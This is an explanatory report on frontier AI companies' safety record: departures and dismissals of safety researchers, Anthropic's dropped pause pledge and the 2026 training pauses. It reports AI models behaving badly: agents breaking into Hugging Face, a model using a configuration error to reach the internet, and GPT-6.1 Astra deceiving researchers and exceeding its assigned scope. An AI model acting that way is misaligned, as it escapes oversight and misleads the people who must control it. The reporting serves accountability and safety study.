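Outsiders also cannot tell how many bad results stay private. The blogger who counted the companies' publications had heard from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that getting resources or permission to publish had become harder. These accounts are second-hand and anonymous, and the blogger still found that safety's share of DeepMind's publications had risen slightly. Companies write many of the tests they report, and Delaney and colleagues warned that companies might design evaluations that look rigorous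 but are easy to pass.

A company earns more credit when it reports the same potentially unflattering measure for every new model, even if the result gets worse. Measures that do not improve with capability are the most useful, because a developer cannot raise them just by training a bigger model. The companies fall short on bias. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy, the score that correlated with reasoning, is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases.

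## What do resignations, dismissals and disbanded teams show?

People who leave a developer are among the few who have seen both its safety agenda and how the company acted on it. The most damaging testimony is about OpenAI in 2024, when Jan Leike quit the superalignment team he led and said that safety had lost out to products. Later cases are more mixed. Some of the people who left OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 objected to advertising or to the speed of the whole industry, while the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that October were asking it to keep its safety commitments.

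| Date | Who | Reason they gave | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, superalignment researcher, dismissed by OpenAI | Says a memo he wrote about weak security cost him his job | He leaked information; his concerns were not the cause |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, OpenAI | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it neared AGI | Proud of its safety record; welcomes debate |
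| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist and co-leader of superalignment, OpenAI | A personal project; confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI | Altman praised him |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-leader of superalignment, OpenAI | Safety had come second to products; too little compute | Altman and Brockman defended its record and promised more safety work |
| May 2024 | Superalignment team, OpenAI | Team closed | Its members would work across the research groups |
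| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness, OpenAI; his team closed too | Wanted independence and freedom to publish | Supported his decision; moved his staff to other teams |
| Late 2024 | Rosie Campbell, AGI Readiness team, OpenAI | Saw no other job there doing the work she cared about | Had offered the team other roles |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment team, OpenAI | Team closed | Routine reorganisation |
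| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research, Anthropic | Hard to let values govern actions; a world "in peril" | Grateful for his work, but he was not its head of safety |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, researcher, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher, Anthropic | The race to build self-improving AI | Its chief executive called for slower development three days later |
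| October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers, dismissed by OpenAI | Say OpenAI used pretexts | They broke rules on sensitive information |
| By October 2026 | David Robinson, a leader on the safety team, OpenAI | Criticised letting companies police themselves | Committed to outside assessors |

### OpenAI in 2024

Leike made the most direct complaint. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He had helped launch the superalignment agenda and then tried to carry it out, so he knew how the company treated it. Other people's accounts of the team's compute support him. But he did not claim that OpenAI's leaders had never been sincere about the plan.

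Sutskever left the same week without criticising anyone. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that promised to build only safe superintelligence and to shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. Those promises suggest what he thought was missing at OpenAI, but this is a guess, and he said publicly that he was confident in OpenAI.

Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which banned criticism of the company, even though he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them in May 2024, and he kept the shares. Someone with only a grudge would be unlikely to risk that much, although a sincere critic can still misjudge an employer.

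John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over the alignment work after Leike, gave the opposite account. When he left for Anthropic that August, he wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. He had less reason than Kokotajlo to be blunt, since he was parting on good terms with longtime colleagues. But he was in a position to know how much support the work had, and critics who quote Leike should quote him too.

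Brundage's departure is harder to classify. He wrote that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute this, and he treated whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. He left mainly to publish more freely and to be, or at least appear, less biased. Those are complaints about doing policy work inside a company, and he would probably have had them at Anthropic or Google DeepMind too.

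OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, The Decoder reported at the time. According to Aschenbrenner's account in *openai 8 the right to warn*, the official reason was mainly a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, and he was told that OpenAI fired him instead of warning him because of the security memo. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. These accounts contradict each other, and no independent public evidence shows which is right.

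### Testimony under oath

Two former insiders repeated some of these complaints in court in 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns its rival xAI, had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Safety still came up, because Musk's side argued that neglecting it was one way OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

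Campbell testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there, Piedmont Exedra reported. She was also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 had less safety experience than those they replaced. At the end of 2024 she learned that the AGI Readiness team would close. OpenAI let its members look for other jobs in the company, but she found none that would let her do the work she wanted. She told the jury it would be difficult to achieve the mission without that work. (The report has her learning of the superalignment team's end at the same time, but OpenAI had announced that in May.)

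Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she accepted that developing commercial AI products takes enormous compute, though she said that compute was not necessarily needed for the mission. She also acknowledged that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That second admission hurt Musk, who was presenting himself as the defender of OpenAI's original purpose while running a competitor. It does much less to answer her complaint, because a company can take more care than xAI and still close the team meant to prepare it for AGI.

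A former xAI engineer sued in June 2026, claiming that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The engineer's claims, like Musk's own, are one side of a dispute.

Natasha McCauley, who had voted to fire Altman and left the board when he returned, testified by video that the directors had heard of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty, and that they had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them. She was defending her own vote, but if she was right, the consequences for a safety agenda are serious, because the board was the body that could make managers follow one, and it depended on those managers for information.

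The paid experts added opinions more than facts. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Two professors on OpenAI's side saw no problem with the for-profit company it had formed in partnership with Microsoft, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

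The case ended on 18 May, when nine advisory jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their verdict at once. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that the jurors never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so neither side can fairly cite the verdict as a judgement on OpenAI's safety work. Musk said he would appeal, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

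### Does closing a team end its work?

In under two years, OpenAI closed three teams responsible for safety or its mission, and each time it said their members would continue working elsewhere in the company. When it closed the superalignment team in May 2024, it said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals.

There is a good argument for putting safety researchers on the teams that train models. There they can change the model, while a separate safety team may write papers that nobody building the product reads. A separate team is also easy to deprive of resources. Superalignment had its own name, a famous leader and a public pledge of compute, and still ran short of it, so a researcher inside a well-funded training group might well have got more done.

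But integration also removes the person responsible for objecting when safety work is short of resources. Because Leike led a team that had been promised compute, he could say publicly that it was struggling to get enough. If OpenAI had spread the same researchers across ten groups, each of them might have lost a few experiments to a product deadline, and nobody would have been responsible for adding up the losses. Long-term questions suffer most, because any group that trains models has a use for someone who can stop them misbehaving, but no product manager urgently needs to know whether the company is ready for AGI.

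Later events at OpenAI fit both sides of the argument. Alignment research continued. Korbak and Balesni joined after the superalignment team had gone and worked on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, and OpenAI has published research and released tests on that subject. But Campbell's testimony suggests that the readiness work largely disappeared, since she was willing to stay but could not find a place there to do it.

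The Mission Alignment team is a weaker example than its name suggests. It had six or seven members, and OpenAI set it up in September 2024 mainly to explain the company's mission to staff and the public, so closing it took little away from alignment research. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". But OpenAI created the team four months after dissolving superalignment, which is odd for a company that thinks safety work goes better without dedicated teams. It may just reorganise often, as it says. If so, outsiders should put little trust in the announcement of a new safety team, because the team may not last long enough to finish its work.

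OpenAI could settle much of this question by stating, whenever it closes a team, who has taken over each of the team's problems and what resources they have. The superalignment announcement listed specific goals, so readers could check such a statement against them.

### The resignations of 2026

Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay she compared the company with Facebook. She feared that a company earning money from advertisers would have a growing incentive to exploit what people tell a chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, even if it kept its first promises. She did not think advertising itself was immoral. Her resignation is relevant to a broader worry that a need for revenue can weaken a company's promises, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI neglected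 its safety agenda, because none of the developers' agendas covers advertising.

Sharma's letter is often quoted but contains little about Anthropic in particular. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in society at large. He described a world in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and talked of studying poetry. He did not name any project that Anthropic had cut or any promise that it had broken. Anthropic replied that he had not been its head of safety, which corrected some headlines but did not address what he wrote.

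Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He said that neither company was acting responsibly, according to Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* He was criticizing the race to build AI that improves itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) date his post to 9 September in *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. They say that public attention to AI risk surged after the post, and that the chief executives' own calls for a slowdown added to it.

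Coxon had built capabilities, so he could speak with authority about how fast the companies were moving, but he had no special knowledge of how Anthropic ran its alignment research. He was also moved partly by events at its rival, OpenAI. He later said that METR's report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shocked him days before he resigned. An AI-generated summary with The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes Anthropic as acknowledging the risks and admitting that it has no clear plan for controlling superintelligent AI. Anthropic had said much the same in 2023, when it called the difficulty of alignment an open question. Coxon was therefore accusing Anthropic of going ahead despite believing this, not of hiding the problem.

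Robinson had just left OpenAI's safety team when he told AP that the White House agreement was "no substitute for hard law" and that OpenAI and its rivals would soon face very serious safety problems. He was criticising the lack of regulation, and OpenAI's leaders also say they want regulation. AP did not report that he had resigned for this reason.

Only Leike, Kokotajlo and, to a lesser degree, Campbell came close to calling OpenAI's safety plans hollow, and all three left in 2024. Critics who list every departure together make the case look broader than it is. Hitzig and Coxon may both be right without adding evidence about whether a company follows its research agenda.

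### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October, and The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account.

The background was a dispute about the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak had co-led a paper arguing that this written reasoning gives people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions, and that companies should preserve it. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that could let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted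 it in an internal OpenAI channel that included Pachocki, and by August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed the new proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy with company secrets removed after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

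On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

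OpenAI's explanation became broader over time without becoming more specific. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. After they published a letter on 8 October, it said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the phrase "pattern of misconduct". A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said throughout that it does not fire people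 for raising concerns.

The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Each remembers being given a different reason. Korbak says he was told it was how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang says she was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She replies that she had once needed access to the inbox, had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

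At the end of October, outsiders still did not know what information OpenAI meant, who had received it, or whether any of it had reached The Information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to answer these questions by 13 November. Their other questions included whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

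The lawmakers' letter, citing The New York Times, says that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If accurate, this is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than the reasons for any dismissal, because it concerns a particular safeguard, a warning and a decision that had consequences. According to the letter, OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it replied to earlier questions from Casar on 31 August.

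It is unclear whether OpenAI fired the researchers for their advocacy. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thought the stated reasons were weak, and found it suspicious that they differed when all three meetings took place at the same time. If the company had found one shared offence, it would presumably have given one reason. A more mundane possibility is that OpenAI was hunting for a leaker under intense public pressure, and panicked when it found that several staff had been talking to its main suspect on an unapproved app that deleted their messages. Balesni himself partly hopes that it was a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Korbak says security-minded researchers consider disappearing messages ordinary good practice, but such messages look worse to an investigator.

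OpenAI could also have solid grounds for dismissal that it can't publish. Employers rarely discuss dismissals, and explaining a leak can mean repeating the leaked information. thezvi accepts there may be legal and ethical reasons for the silence, but thinks OpenAI's record justifies scepticism, citing Aschenbrenner's dismissal. The evidence so far is too thin to establish retaliation or to clear OpenAI, which holds nearly all of it.

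The effect on other staff does not depend on the motive. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. This is second-hand, and he is a party to the dispute, but at least some staff probably have become more afraid to speak up. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, to keep bringing in outside assessors, and to keep its models' reasoning readable. OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, though, as thezvi notes, it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

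Their fear that OpenAI would use the firings to drop its outside assessors has not fully come true. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November with four of these assessors, including METR, which had by then hired Greenblatt, but former OpenAI safety researchers consider the terms unacceptable.

### How much can departures prove?

Safety researchers leave jobs for the same reasons as everyone else. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept about 67 per cent of its staff through their second year, against 80 per cent at Anthropic and 78 per cent at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's figure is equivalent to losing about 18 per cent of staff a year. If it had 300 safety staff and lost them at that rate, about 54 would leave each year, so a departure every week would be normal.

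A single resignation in protest is weak evidence that a company is insincere about safety. Suppose each safety researcher has a 1 per cent chance of resigning in protest in a given year at a sincere company and a 3 per cent chance at an insincere one. With 300 researchers, the probability of at least one such resignation is 95 per cent at the sincere company and almost 100 per cent at the insincere one. The number of resignations is much more informative, since it would average about three a year at the sincere company and nine at the insincere one.

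One estimate from 2024 does suggest more than ordinary turnover. Kokotajlo told Fortune that August that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AGI and only about 16 were left. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of leaving in a year, the probability of losing 14 or more would be under one in a thousand. The departures were not independent, because people leave when their managers and friends do, and the boardroom crisis had affected the whole company. Kokotajlo was also a critic making an estimate from outside. Even so, losing nearly half the group within months needs some special explanation, and Leike's account provides one.

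Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, which suggests that they thought they could do better alignment work there. But Anthropic may also have offered them better jobs, and joining it gave them a financial interest in its reputation. At best, such moves indicate how two companies compare, and Coxon, who had worked at both, did not think either was acting responsibly.

Many people with similar worries stay. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reported that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, which had not happened with earlier resignations of this kind. Wang said she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed this was 8 to 10 per cent of employees at the frontier developers. These people have no grievance about losing a job and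 could be harmed by speaking up, so their agreement makes it harder to dismiss those who left as disgruntled. But their staying suggests they think they can do more good inside, or that the pay is worth it. Anthropic staff had an extra reason to delay leaving in 2026, since the company sold shares to the public that November.

Before OpenAI fired him, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni wrote publicly, while an employee, that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. That openness was stronger evidence in OpenAI's favour than any statement from its press office. It is weaker evidence now because other staff cannot be sure why the two men lost their jobs.

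People who leave quietly may have nothing to complain about, or may not be free to speak. OpenAI released most former staff from its non-disparagement terms in 2024, and Anthropic has said it does not plan to enforce the agreements it used with some leavers. Ordinary confidentiality still covers the facts that would test an agenda, such as budgets, refused requests and delayed experiments. Leavers can say that a company's priorities are wrong without breaking a contract, but they usually cannot publish the internal records that would prove it, which is one reason why so many public resignations are vague. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, asked the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk with boards, regulators and the public without retaliation.

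Google DeepMind is missing from the table, but its researchers' relative silence doesn't mean that they are satisfied. However, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI and the best-known person to leave Google over AI risk, said that the company had acted very responsibly. He left in May 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected Google.

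Public departures can also change what a company does. Wiblin argues that developers fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make hiring and keeping people harder. OpenAI's reversal on its exit agreements supports his argument. The company had used the terms for years but dropped them within days of the publicity that followed the 2024 resignations.

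## Have the companies kept safety commitments when keeping them was costly?

The companies' record is mixed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause by mid-2026. But between August and November, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training and cancelled the release of a model, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. Written promises explain little of this, since Anthropic delayed training nine months after it dropped the rule that might have required a delay.

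### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a safety framework of this kind. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set safeguards for each. ASL-3, for instance, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to make or use biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

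The policy did sometimes conflict with Anthropic's commercial interests. In February 2025, safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were about to launch new models. He ordered more tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a Spanish-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei called the decision painful, but a delay of a few days is only weak evidence that the company would keep a promise to stop.

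Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had done little about AI safety and had turned towards competitiveness. Third, no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

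In comments to the press, Anthropic put more emphasis on competition. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" as well as the lack of regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

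In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, found that the change had not lowered any safeguard already in place and that Anthropic still promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. But Anthropic had moved stronger measures, such as protecting its models from theft by hostile states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it would adopt only if other companies did or if it had a clear lead.

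The new version also dropped a threshold for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The only remaining threshold is much higher and applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. By September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the work on its next models. That may not have met the old threshold, since leading some projects isn't the same as replacing a junior researcher, but it was probably getting close.

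In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals. It also promised to try to match any rival's more effective safeguard if the cost was similar. Williams and Freund thought the reports valuable, particularly because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that the reports get outside review only in narrow circumstances.

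Anthropic did not technically break its word. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor, and the second version widened this escape clause to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made this point in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless.

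Anthropic deserves some blame for the misunderstanding. It was known for having made a binding pledge, although a footnote contained an escape clause, and Williams and Freund say it failed to correct this impression. For more than two years, it therefore got credit for a stronger promise than it had made. This fits the charge of positioning better than the charge of insincerity, because the policy did lead Anthropic to build safeguards, and the company announced and explained the change.

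Williams and Freund went from a negative view to a mildly favourable one because they would rather a company admit its limits than keep a promise it won't follow. They are right about that, but the argument from competition applies only to promises that would put a company at a disadvantage. As they note, Anthropic could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the goals in its roadmap, or required board approval to release models above a certain capability. A company that regretted losing the pause pledge could have offered these substitutes without falling behind its competitors.

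### Retreats across the industry

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, reported that Anthropic was not alone. Its AI Safety Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents up to 3 June and surveyed all nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

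| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety (preparing for AI that threatens humanity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |

According to the index, the first four companies weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds, and some made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the graders, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than anything the companies have written, though Anthropic's new policy does allow it to release a model even after reporting that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high.

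Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI and that several of its graders share its worries, so a different panel might have given kinder grades. The finding about pledges depends less on the graders' opinions because anyone can compare the old and new documents, and Anthropic confirms its own change. The case against the other companies is less clear. The index asks Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", but its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta address other issues, such as the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule their safety advisers.

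Shortly before the index came out, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But none of them offered to go first, and all made their support conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that outsiders could verify.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the Pentagon as a customer when it refused to lift them. This is probably the clearest case of a developer losing business over its own limits. The restrictions are narrow, though. When interviewers pressed Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed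 around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

### What OpenAI gave up

The index's evidence cutoff fell two months before the first serious pause. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned frontier run was still on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, traces the decision to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to internal tests on 7 August. After those tests, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. OpenAI said its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks of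 developing and testing such models.

OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost". Experts estimated that the compute it used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The lost time was probably more expensive, but other research and product work continued, as did smaller training runs that tested the new safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September.

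OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause covered training of its most capable models and its own internal use of them. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access. OpenAI told the public on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

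Outsiders have only partly confirmed that OpenAI's systems are safer. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

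OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint than either pause. The company held back a model that it expected to be a major improvement, because of internal test results that no outsider had seen. It had planned to release the model in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in those tests. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

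But OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The cancelled model was due in October, so the delay was only about two and a half to seven weeks. The replacement scored 5.2 per cent higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It is also the first of OpenAI's public models that the company rates "high" for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI said it had expanded monitoring and tightened its filters in response. OpenAI could best show that the cancellation achieved its purpose by publishing results from the same tests on the cancelled model and its replacement.

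### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had said in August that it did not need to slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would postpone it further if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that he attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and said no specific incident had caused it.

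Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that they would make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all, UA.News reported. The model may even end up better, because its designers will have had longer to improve their methods. Still, Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week halt loses about as much progress as a 12-week halt would have in late 2025.

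Along with the delay, Anthropic now bars the use of any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models for its first 14 days, except for safety work. It also stopped general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals. If the halt on releases lasts, it could cost Anthropic more than the training delay, which has no immediate effect on customers. They can already compare Anthropic's existing models with new ones from OpenAI and Google.

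| Decision | What stopped | What continued | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Smaller runs, other research, products | Large run restarted on 28 August; GPT-6 Astra released in September |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | Tests of its defences | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
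| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of existing models | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks; new frontier releases | Smaller research projects | Decision on an extension due by January |

The delay weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge. In February it argued that a company acting alone would fall behind, and in November it acted alone. The two are compatible, because a six-week delay is much easier to bear than an open-ended pause that lasts until a safeguard works. But Anthropic was evidently able to do more than version 3.0 required, and it could have written a short, fixed delay into the policy.

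Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, but Amodei held it back for further safety tests, partly because he feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Anthropic had no published commitment to honour at the time, and few people outside the company knew the model existed, so publicity seems an unlikely motive.

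### Google DeepMind and Meta

Neither Google nor Meta is publicly known to have halted frontier training as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, although one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

That does not prove Google takes less care. A company with better safeguards would have less reason to stop, and a company can delay a launch without saying why. But the index could not identify anyone at Google DeepMind who could halt a release independently of its top executives. Outsiders therefore have to trust those executives to make the decision under pressure from close competitors.

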